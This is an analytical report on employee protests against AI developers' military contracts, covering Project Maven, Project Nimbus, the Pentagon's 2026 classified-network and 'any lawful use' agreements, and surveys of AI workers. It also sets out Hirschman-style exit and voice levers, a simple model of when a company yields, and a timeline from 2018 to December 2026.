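# Employee protests against military AI contracts as a check on AI developers

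## What AI developers sell to militaries and what employees could check

Since 2018, employees of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other AI developers have organised against the sale of their employers' technology to armed forces. They have signed petitions, leaked documents, held sit-ins, resigned and tried to form unions. They oppose military AI contracts, under which a company supplies AI models, cloud computing or engineering help to an armed force or defence ministry. In most of these disputes, the customer is either Israel's defence ministry or the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025.

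The effect of employee protests depends partly on what people inside the company know. Employees have to know about a sale before they can object to it, and the company can enforce limits on how its AI is used only if it can observe that use.

### Cloud computing, models and engineers

In 2021, Google and Amazon Web Services signed a $1.2 billion deal with Israel, called Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing, which means renting out storage and processing power in their data centres. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the terms bar both companies from shutting the service down or denying it to particular government bodies. Cloud deals often include AI tools as well. Training materials leaked in 2022 listed face detection and object tracking among the tools available to Israeli state departments, including the defence ministry,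 though Google maintains that its work with Israel is not directed at sensitive or classified military workloads. Microsoft says it supplies the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as translation.

General-purpose models, such as Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, are trained for many tasks rather than one. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards of up to $200 million each (Intelligence Community News, *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*). That December it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that runs Gemini for unclassified work such as drafting documents (Arroyo 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the platform in its first five months, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

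Engineering help is the least visible part of what AI developers sell to militaries. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages that reporters obtained by suing for the 2025 contracts. All four companies had agreed to run simulated scenarios with the Pentagon and to brief officials on the direction of their models' development, and the Pentagon could brief them on military missions in return. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract went further and provided for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands.

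In 2018 a Google engineer could tell whether their work was military, because Project Maven, the Pentagon programme at issue that year, was a distinct project that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. This is harder to tell with a general-purpose model, because whoever improves Gemini for students or programmers also improves what the Pentagon receives. A memorandum from the Department of War (2026), which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January, made it a main buying criterion that suppliers deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that staff who work on general-purpose models never expected to work for a defence contractor. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory,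 worried in the same article that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways".

One could reply that makers of trucks and spreadsheets are in the same position, and that one researcher's work is only weakly connected to any one military decision. Company leaders also defend the sales on their merits. Google said it was proud to support national security, in a statement carried by the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), even as the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms.

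### How a company approves a deal, and who hears of it

In a large technology company, a sales team for government customers usually negotiates a deal, lawyers settle the wording and a senior executive signs. Some companies also conduct an internal ethics review to decide whether a product or deal is acceptable. Outsiders see only parts of this process. For example, Tom's Hardware reported that in February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after such a review.

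Two months later, Google agreed to supply its models for classified work through an amendment to an existing contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Staff have little to notice when a contract is amended, because there is no new bid or product launch and the scope can grow under the same contract name. The Intercept found that later versions of the 2025 contracts contained extra deliverables, whose descriptions the government had blacked out.

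Google employees learned of the negotiations from the press. On Monday 27 April, more than 580 of them asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work, in a letter quoted in The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. According to Bloomberg's source, Google signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues still did not know of the deal a week later, and that an internal memo about military partnerships had not explicitly acknowledged it.

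OpenAI was more open with its staff. Chief executive Sam Altman sent them a memo on the company's approach before announcing its own agreement in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*, and the company published some of the wording the next day. But Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that other clauses might undermine the published ones. Members of Congress have learned little more. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth in July that, despite earlier requests, the Pentagon had disclosed only that the contracts allow lawful operational use on classified systems.

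An employee who finds out about a military contract has few places to take an objection. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, knew nothing of Nimbus when she joined in 2023. She told Breese that a senior manager turned down her request to discuss it in a team meeting, and that the company deleted links she posted internally if they contained the word "genocide". She resigned in October 2026. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind staff who are trying to unionise want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Their demand suggests that they do not have a dependable one now.

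### Classified networks and "any lawful use"

A classified network is a government computer system closed to outsiders, and the supplier of an AI model normally cannot see how the model is used there. The US government classifies its secrets as confidential, secret or top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. The 2026 agreements cover two grades of network. Impact Level 6 handles secret data, and Impact Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Reuters reports that military staff use such networks for work including mission planning and weapons targeting.

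Developers receive no data back from air-gapped networks, which are cut off from the public internet. Google therefore cannot see the questions users put to its model, the answers it gives or the decisions that follow, according to The Next Web. Anthropic has the longest experience here, since Scientific American dates Claude's arrival on a secret-level platform to late 2024, apparently the first for any large language model. The company told a US appeals court that it has no visibility and no "kill switch" after deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Developers can also lack visibility when no secrecy is involved. In 2025 Microsoft conceded that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, Fortune reported.

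An "any lawful use" contract term lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier. Hegseth's January memorandum ordered officials to put it into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July 2026. Defense One (2026) explained that, in practice, a use of AI need only meet the legal standard that governs military force in general. The Pentagon argues that a private company should not dictate what the armed forces may do in wartime. This argument has some democratic weight, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier. But the law sets few limits in the two areas that worry staff most. Warren notes that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, and legal experts told Nolan that agencies may lawfully buy Americans' personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it.

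The two arrangements reinforce each other, because a supplier needs a view of the network to know when to use its veto, and without a veto it could do little except complain about a use it opposed. Google's April agreement appears to leave it with neither. According to Tom's Hardware, the contract includes language that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters on request. Microsoft was in a stronger position in 2025, when the press made allegations about an Israeli customer. It could enforce its standard terms of service, which bound the customer and, as Microsoft (2025) told its staff, prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

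OpenAI disputes the claim that a supplier cannot see how its model is used on a classified network. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs its own safety filters, keeps engineers and researchers with security clearances "in the loop" and can end the contract if the government breaks it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) also contrasts OpenAI's arrangement with Google's on who controls the filters. If OpenAI's arrangement works as described, a small group of cleared employees can see some of how the military uses the model. They could not freely share classified details with colleagues, so most employees would still have to rely on the company's account.

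### Limiting business and judging risk

Employee protest might lead a company to sell less to militaries, or on narrower terms, without changing its judgment of how dangerous a model or use is. For example, executives might drop a contract to keep valued engineers while still thinking the work harmless. Protest might also change that judgment without limiting sales, if executives come to share the engineers' fears but sell anyway because a competitor would.

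Developers judge risk in two ways. In an ethics review, they consider the deal, including who the customer is and what it wants. In a capability assessment, they test what the model can do and whether that could cause serious harm, regardless of the customer. Many developers describe their approach to this testing in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. For the drone-swarm contest, an ethics review would cover whether Google should help build the swarm at all, and a capability assessment would cover whether a model could direct it and how badly the model might fail. A deal can pass one and fail the other. The DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that Google was supplying general-purpose models that nobody had specifically trained or evaluated for surveillance or weapons, which is a concern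 about both the deal and the models.

Developers also sell risk judgments. The 2025 contracts scheduled "risk forecasting" exercises, in which the companies would warn the Pentagon of dangers in coming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies reporting on their own products have a conflict of interest, and that their forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them. Hegseth's memorandum instructs the Pentagon, the buyer of these forecasts, to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between a model's behaviour and what people intend.

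### A scale of outcomes

The results of protest range from a company giving up a contract to no observable change. The scale below lists them roughly from most to least binding.

| Outcome | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract ended | The company leaves a contract or lets it lapse | Google and Project Maven, 2019 |
| Service cut | The company keeps the customer but withdraws some services | Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025 |
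| Terms changed | Company and customer rewrite the contract | OpenAI's added surveillance wording, March 2026 |
| Policy written | The company adopts a rule for future deals | Google's AI Principles, 2018 |
| Review ordered | The company investigates a deal or a use | Microsoft's reviews of Israeli military use, 2025 |
| Information disclosed | The company reveals something it had kept back | Microsoft's list of services to Israel's defence ministry, 2025 |
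| No visible effect | The deal goes ahead as planned | Google's classified agreement, April 2026 |

An outcome that ranks high on the scale may not last, and staff may not have caused it. Palantir, a US defence software company, took over Maven after Google left, and Google deleted the list of banned uses from its AI Principles in 2025. The scale also leaves out changes in how employers treat staff. In November 2026, for example, Google decided not to hold former UK staff to a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids employees to criticise the company.

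### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

The Next Web is the source for most of the Google entries up to April 2026.

- **2018:** About 4,000 Google employees sign a petition against Project Maven, and at least 12 resign.
- **2018:** Google adopts its AI Principles, with a list of uses it will not pursue.
- **March 2019:** Google's Maven contract expires.
- **2021:** Google and Amazon sign Project Nimbus with Israel.
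- **December 2022:** Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle win shares of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract.
- **2024:** OpenAI drops its ban on "military and warfare" uses, as The Intercept recounts.
- **April 2024:** Google employees hold sit-ins against Nimbus, and the company dismisses participants.
- **Late 2024:** Anthropic's Claude becomes available on a secret-level Palantir platform.
- **February 2025:** Google removes the list of banned uses from its AI Principles.
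- **May 2025:** Microsoft says a first review found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza.
- **14 July 2025:** The Pentagon announces awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- **25 September 2025:** Microsoft reports on a second review and cuts some services to an Israeli military unit.
- **October 2025:** Leaked Nimbus documents reveal a secret code for alerting Israel to foreign legal demands for its data, Breese recounts.
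- **9 December 2025:** The Pentagon launches GenAI.mil with Gemini.
- **9 January 2026:** Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording into Pentagon AI contracts.
- **February 2026:** Google leaves the drone-swarm contest.
- **February 2026:** About 800 Google and 100 OpenAI employees sign a letter backing Anthropic's limits on military use.
- **27 February 2026:** OpenAI reaches its classified agreement with the Pentagon.
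- **2 March 2026:** OpenAI announces added limits on domestic surveillance.
- **4 March 2026:** Anthropic receives its supply-chain risk designation, a label that bars or discourages use of a supplier in defence work, according to Amodei (2026).
- **Late March 2026:** A US district court temporarily blocks the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, as noted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*.
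- **27 April 2026:** More than 580 Google employees ask Pichai to refuse classified work, and Google signs its agreement the same day.
- **1 May 2026:** The Pentagon announces classified-network agreements with eight companies.
- **5 May 2026:** DeepMind's UK staff ask for recognition of two unions, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).
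- **20 May 2026:** Google declines but offers mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).
- **June 2026:** News breaks that a Google director has resigned over the Pentagon contracts, as told by Collins (2026), in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*.
- **August 2026:** A federal judge overturns Anthropic's designation, The Intercept reports.
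- **20 October 2026:** Liguori formally resigns from DeepMind, a departure covered by Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.
- **Early November 2026:** Google tells UK staff it will not enforce the non-disparagement clause against former employees.
- **12 November 2026:** The two unions apply to the UK's Central Arbitration Committee, which handles recognition disputes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).
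- **1 December 2026:** Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's London staff will vote on a union soon.

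## How employee protest puts pressure on a company

Employees of AI developers have no vote on military contracts. They can only make a contract more damaging to the company or persuade executives that it is a mistake. The usual terms for this come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation is going wrong, people can leave, which Hirschman called "exit", or speak up and try to fix the problem, which he called "voice". Loyalty makes people more inclined to stay and use voice.

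Protest is weaker when dissatisfied people can easily leave, but it also depends on the possibility that they will, as Lowenstein (2025) explains in an essay on Hirschman's book. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which lost their most dissatisfied freight customers to private truckers. Those customers were also the most likely to demand better service. Similarly, the researchers who care most about military use may be the first to leave an AI company, and their colleagues may then protest less. But if no employee would ever leave, management can ignore a petition until interest in it fades.

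Some managers are glad to see dissenters go. strategy+business's *Exit strategies* applies Hirschman's argument to staff and warns that companies may trade malcontents back and forth without improving. This could easily happen in AI, because a researcher who leaves Google over its Pentagon agreement will find that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have signed similar ones.

Protest also has a free-rider problem, since everyone who wants a contract cancelled benefits if it is, whether or not they took a risk. Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections*, observed that people who seem apathetic often expect someone else to make the effort. But he thought that on public issues, taking part can feel like a reward rather than a burden. For example, motorists who dislike a car's styling buy another car, but they complain about safety problems. By this reasoning, employees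 who object to military contracts would speak up as well as look for another job.

### The levers

**Threatened resignation.** When an engineer leaves, the company has to pay for a replacement and loses knowledge of its systems, and projects may slip. The harm depends heavily on who leaves. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees who filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Signing a brief is not a threat to resign, but it showed that people Google would very much want to keep disagreed with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, based a plan that year on the influence of a few senior researchers. The threat to resign fails if the company doubts that people will leave or can easily replace them, but people do sometimes leave. In a small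 UK survey cited in *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers.

**Refusal of work.** An employee who refuses a project keeps their job, at least for a while, and the company must find someone else or accept a delay. Outsiders can also refuse to cooperate. Belfield recounts that in April 2018, 50 researchers pledged to boycott the South Korean university KAIST over suspected work on autonomous weapons with an arms company, and KAIST soon clarified that it would not do such work. Refusal fails when colleagues are willing to take over. Military work on a general-purpose model is also hard to refuse, because there may be no separate military task to turn down. A strike would avoid this problem. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October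 2026, told Steinhorn that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that their makers could not withstand a strike, though she did not think one was close.

Bad publicity can make a company lose customers. Belfield argues that Google is more exposed to this than Palantir, because Google relies on the public using its services while Palantir relies on a few large clients. In early 2026, in the days after the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI instead of Anthropic, Anthropic's app became the most downloaded in the Apple and Android stores, according to Fortune (2026). Employees can take only part of the credit for this reaction, because the dispute was already national news. Publicity loses its force when people stop paying attention, or when customers can't switch to a rival that behaves differently. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that Google seemed to be hoping people had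 moved on after the uproar over OpenAI.

When employees leak information that contradicts a company's public statements, executives may have to explain the discrepancy. Press revelations about an Israeli customer led Microsoft to conduct a review and then cut services. Employees can't apply this pressure if they know nothing worth disclosing. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) found that only 17% of the AI professionals surveyed always knew who funded their projects. Belfield notes that non-disclosure agreements also deter people from talking, even after they leave.

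**Harm to recruitment.** If good candidates turn a company down, it has to pay more or settle for weaker ones. The best recent evidence suggests this threat is modest. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Ethical concerns ranked last among six considerations, behind pay, location and workplace culture, and 65% of respondents had applied to at least one of five large technology companies. The researchers also told some respondents about company practices that clashed with their stated concerns, on military work or other issues. Only 55% of those who had applied to such a company said they were now less likely to do so. Many argued that someone else would take the job anyway.

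**Anticipation of trouble.** Executives may avoid a deal because they expect staff to fight it, so the company loses the business without a protest. Beatrice Nolan reports that the revolt over Project Maven made Google wary of defence work in general. This could be the most important form of pressure, but it is very hard to measure because a deal that nobody proposed leaves no record. It weakens once executives see a company get through a protest without lasting damage. Managers who expect trouble also have a reason to keep deals quiet and make organising harder. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, said that Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network afterwards.

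### When a company yields

A simple rule captures how these costs compare with the benefits of a contract. A company gives up a contract when

L > V + F + P

where L is the expected loss from protest if the company goes ahead, V is the value of the contract, F is the future business it would put at risk by withdrawing, and P is the expected penalty that the customer could impose. "Expected" means that each possible loss counts in proportion to its probability. The rule is close to the definition of bargaining power that Belfield uses, which is the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own.

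The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose executives expect 25 engineers to resign, at a cost of $1 million each, and see a 20% chance that bad publicity will lose them $50 million of other business. The expected loss from protest is then $25 million plus $10 million, or $35 million. Now suppose the company faces the same protest over two contracts. With the larger contract, executives also see a 30% chance that the customer will retaliate in a way that costs them $2 billion, an expected loss of $600 million.

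| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | Small contract, no penalty | Large contract, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from protest (L) | 35 | 35 |
| Value of the contract, as profit (V) | 10 | 200 |
| Future business at stake (F) | 15 | 500 |
| Expected penalty (P) | 0 | 600 |
| Cost of withdrawing (V + F + P) | 25 | 1,300 |
| What the company does | Withdraws | Goes ahead |

For the large contract, protest would have to cost the company about 37 times as much before it withdrew, or 20 times as much without the penalty. Adding more engineers of the same kind is unlikely to be enough. But if the people threatening to leave include the leaders of the company's main model, and executives see a 30% chance of a delay costing $5 billion, the expected loss rises by $1.5 billion and the company should withdraw. A few key employees can therefore put more pressure on the company than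 a thousand who sign a petition.

Executives considering whether to refuse military terms face a realistic risk of a government penalty. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon told the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months, according to Beatrice Nolan. A federal judge has since overturned the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, so executives may now think such a penalty less likely to survive in court. But they would still have to expect months of uncertainty and legal costs.

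The rule does not account for the business a company can gain by refusing a customer. Anthropic's downloads suggest this can happen, and it would lower the cost of withdrawing. The rule also leaves out executives' options other than going ahead or pulling out. If they can calm most of the protest by publishing part of a contract or tightening its wording, they will usually prefer that to giving up the revenue. Protest over large contracts is therefore likely to produce small concessions more often than cancellations.

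A customer that can easily buy from a competitor has less reason to accept a supplier's conditions. Some employees have tried to solve this by organising across companies. On 27 February 2026, two coalitions that included staff of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged their employers to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's demands (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, 2026). A joint refusal would leave the Pentagon with fewer alternatives, but each company would also stand to gain by making a deal while the others refused. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the appeals.

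### What surveys of AI workers show

The expected loss depends on how many employees object and what they would do about it. The survey most favourable to protesters is by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019, they surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about 17% of those they contacted. Some 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for military surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Most respondents (59%) supported Google's decision to leave Maven, and 9% opposed it.

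Aiken and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found much less hostility. Between March and May 2020, they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies and received 160 responses. Asked how they felt about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Each respondent also considered one of several hypothetical contracts. For a project to predict extreme weather for US disaster relief, 86% were willing to take part, compared with 42% for one to give US soldiers augmented-reality headsets. Only around 20 people saw each of these versions, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is large. Asked what they would do if their employer bid for the contract, respondents were least likely to choose public protest, resignation or speaking out publicly.

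Differences in the questions and respondents help reconcile the two surveys. Zhang and colleagues asked about resigning over lethal autonomous weapons, the use that researchers disliked most, and their respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities. Aiken and colleagues asked company staff about milder projects. It is also easier to say in a survey that you would resign than to resign.

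A larger survey by the research organisation RAND is consistent with this. According to ExecutiveGov (2022), it covered 1,178 software engineers, including staff of Silicon Valley companies and defence contractors, between December 2020 and April 2021. CSET later compared the results with its own survey and reported that 71% of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, though most were comfortable with a wide variety of other military uses. Only about 1% of the people RAND approached took part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. CSET also noted that being uncomfortable with a use is different from being unwilling to work on it.

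The 2026 student survey is more recent but covers people at the start of their careers. Among the final-year students and recent graduates, 48% had no concern about the military using their labour and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Respondents guessed that only 17% of their field was concerned. If employees also underestimate their colleagues' concern, a petition can be useful even if management ignores it, because it shows concerned staff that more of their colleagues agree with them than they thought. Google and OpenAI employees made a similar point in their February 2026 letter, writing that the Pentagon's approach "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios, 2026).

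None of these surveys measured opinion at the leading AI companies after the 2026 agreements, but they suggest that employees would object far more to a contract for autonomous weapons than to one for logistics or office work. "Any lawful use" terms make this distinction harder to apply, since one contract can cover all three.

### Bargaining power since 2018

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, attributed the successes of AI activism up to 2019 to a coherent shared culture and high demand for scarce AI talent. He considered five factors that affect workers' bargaining power and thought four were favourable. AI companies sold products that needed constant upkeep, depended on skilled people who were hard to replace, hired in a tight labour market and had staff who were fairly committed to acting together. The exception was the structure of bargaining, since few tech workers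 had unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, seemed to agree about the value of scarce talent, saying in a 2019 interview quoted by Belfield that "researchers individually have a lot of power" and should vote with their feet.

Belfield also gave reasons why this could change. More graduates would enter the field, companies might move from research towards implementation, which needs less specialised staff, and a larger community might be less united. Much of this is now visible among ordinary software engineers. Laura Nolan told Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened employees, and that companies think AI may be able to replace engineers. The DeepMind researcher in the same article said automation had made it harder to mount the sort of resistance Google faced in 2018. Abdalla and colleagues found the same anxiety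 among job-seekers, many of whom felt they could not be selective.

Top AI researchers are in a different position. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's London researchers are hard to replace, that the human resources team worries about attrition and that the company has not had layoffs in years. The technology also changes so quickly that newcomers are difficult to train. Her sources support the union and have reason to exaggerate their leverage, but a company that avoids layoffs while others are cutting staff probably values the people it has. The employees are not sure their leverage will last, and told Steinhorn that they want to unionise now, before companies can claim that automation makes researchers replaceable too.

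Belfield's claim about scarcity therefore still holds for a small group, but it is no longer a good guide to the power of tech workers in general. Unions could help this group share its leverage with colleagues, but they remain rare. Steinhorn cites US figures showing that 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to a union, compared with 10% in other industries.

Belfield's analysis of who can block military AI has become less accurate. In an appendix, he treated employees, managers and the US government as three "veto players", all of whom had to agree before leading AI organisations would work widely with the military. This was reasonable when Google's staff had just helped push the company out of Project Maven. But by May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms similar to Google's. Staff at one company can now at most veto their own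 employer's participation, and the Pentagon can get much the same service from another company.

### Who should decide how armed forces use AI

The main objection to employee protest is that an elected government is responsible for how its armed forces fight, and nobody elected a contractor's staff. Supporters of military work add that a country owes good equipment to the people it sends into danger. Alexander Karp, Palantir's chief executive, made this argument in 2020, as Aiken and colleagues recount. In YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026), a poll of 1,120 US adult citizens, 62% agreed and 14% disagreed with a statement that the country should build the software its troops request, just as it would supply a Marine with a better rifle. The statement also endorsed continued debate about military action abroad, which may have made it easier to accept.

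Protesters are also a small minority. On 26 February 2026, according to Axios, the letter backing limits on military AI had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. The totals later rose to about 800 and 100, which were roughly 0.4% of the nearly 200,000 people employed by Google's parent company and 1% of OpenAI's staff of fewer than 10,000. These percentages understate support among the people who build AI, since most of Google's employees do other jobs, and some who agree will have been afraid to sign. But not everyone who stayed silent can be counted as a supporter, since many AI professionals told Aiken and colleagues that they were neutral. AI researchers also differ from the voters whom the armed forces serve. Zhang and colleagues found that, on a scale from 0 to 3, AI researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average trust score of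 0.73, whereas the American public gave it 1.56.

One reply is that people don't need majority support to act on their conscience. Someone who refuses to help build a targeting system is deciding what to do with their own labour, and the government remains free to find someone else. This is a good defence of resigning and of a right to refuse work. It is a weaker defence of demanding that the whole company drop a contract, because that also decides for colleagues who would be happy to do the work.

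Employees also know things that politicians do not. Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers are in a good position to highlight new risks because they work closely with the technology. For example, the DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that current large language models are too slow and too large to run on board a drone, but worried that today's contracts would set a precedent for more capable systems. Engineers are well placed to judge what the models can do, but the worry about precedent is partly a prediction about politics, on which they have no special authority.

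Employee protest might be unnecessary if outside oversight worked well. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, includes the complaint that policymakers depend on industry voices and have "no independent capacity for evaluation". Congress has also struggled to obtain the terms of the Pentagon's AI contracts. Employees who reveal what a contract allows can therefore help elected representatives oversee it. This argument supports disclosure more clearly than blocking a sale.

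Many Americans think a supplier should be able to refuse some of what the government wants. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 US adults commissioned by the think tank ITIF (2026), 53% said that companies should have the right to restrict their AI from uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, Change Research asked voters what should happen if a company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes. The company should decide, according to 42%, while 23% favoured a compromise and 17% said the military should be able to use the technology regardless. Both polls were about the rights of companies, however, and people who trust a company to set limits may not want its staff to do so.

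Protesters at a single company do not take the decision away from an elected government, because executives still choose whether to sell and the government can turn to other suppliers. The democratic objection would be much stronger if employees achieved the joint refusal that the February letters called for, because a government that could not buy a capability from any leading developer would have lost a real choice to unelected people.

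## How protest ended Google's part in Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Image-recognition models drew boxes around objects such as vehicles and buildings in each frame and labelled them, so that analysts could concentrate on what looked important. Google joined in September 2017 and left in March 2019, after the best-known employee protest against military AI.

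### What Google agreed to build

Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who ran Maven day to day, wanted Google more than any other supplier. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, told Hendrix (*Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, 2026) that Cukor got no response from DeepMind, then failed to interest Google Brain, another of the company's research groups. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, agreed to supply algorithms to identify objects in drone video. Cukor also hoped for a display that Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war".

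Maven's early software, which came from several suppliers, worked poorly. It analyzed each video frame separately, so the boxes it drew around objects flickered on and off, and special operators in Somalia soon disconnected it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the software's detections were wrong even after it had begun to prove useful. In one live raid, though, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

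Google played down the military purpose. A spokesman said the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only", according to eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images*. People, not Maven's algorithms, selected targets and ordered strikes, sources told the Center for Public Integrity for *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*. But the algorithms helped analysts narrow down potential targets, and Manson concluded that Maven's backers had intended it for targeting all along, despite officials' public statements.

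*Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (The Intercept, 2018) describes company emails from September 2017. In them, Aileen Black, who sold to the Pentagon for Google, put the deal's total value at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. She expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this as a forecast of Google's revenue, but she may have meant Maven's whole budget, which was $221 million in fiscal 2020.

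Black also linked Maven to a much larger Pentagon contract, apparently JEDI, which was for cloud computing and worth up to $10 billion over ten years. She wrote that because of Maven, the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's security certification, which she called "priceless".

Google had signed through an intermediary, ECS Federal, under a contract which barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's chief scientist, warned colleagues that journalists would treat any hint of AI weapons as "red meat". Black predicted that the news would get out anyway and suggested that Google announce it on its own terms, but the company never did.

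### From a mailing list to a mass petition

In late February 2018, information about the contract circulated on an internal mailing list, and in early March Gizmodo and The Intercept made it public. Employees then wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai. Their letter, reproduced in the Software Ethics Casebook, begins, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked Pichai to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 people had signed the letter by mid-April, and nearly 4,000 by mid-May.

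Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, defended the contract to staff, saying it was worth "only" $9 million, well below the figure in the emails. Fortune (2018) reported that at a town hall in April she apologised that Google had signed before it had ethical guidelines for such work, and promised to take on nothing similar until it had written some. Meredith Whittaker, a Google researcher who helped organise the petition, argued against the contract in a company debate.

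Despite these concessions, about a dozen employees resigned in May, the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018). Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract as 4,000 Workers* (2018) quotes one who had realised that "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google". Laura Nolan, an engineer in Dublin, also left that year. Google had asked her to work on the computing systems behind Maven, and she felt she was contributing to killings, although she did not build the image recognition herself.

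More than 90 academics outside Google joined the protest, calling on the company to leave Maven and support a treaty against autonomous weapons, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. More than 1,000 researchers later backed the appeal.

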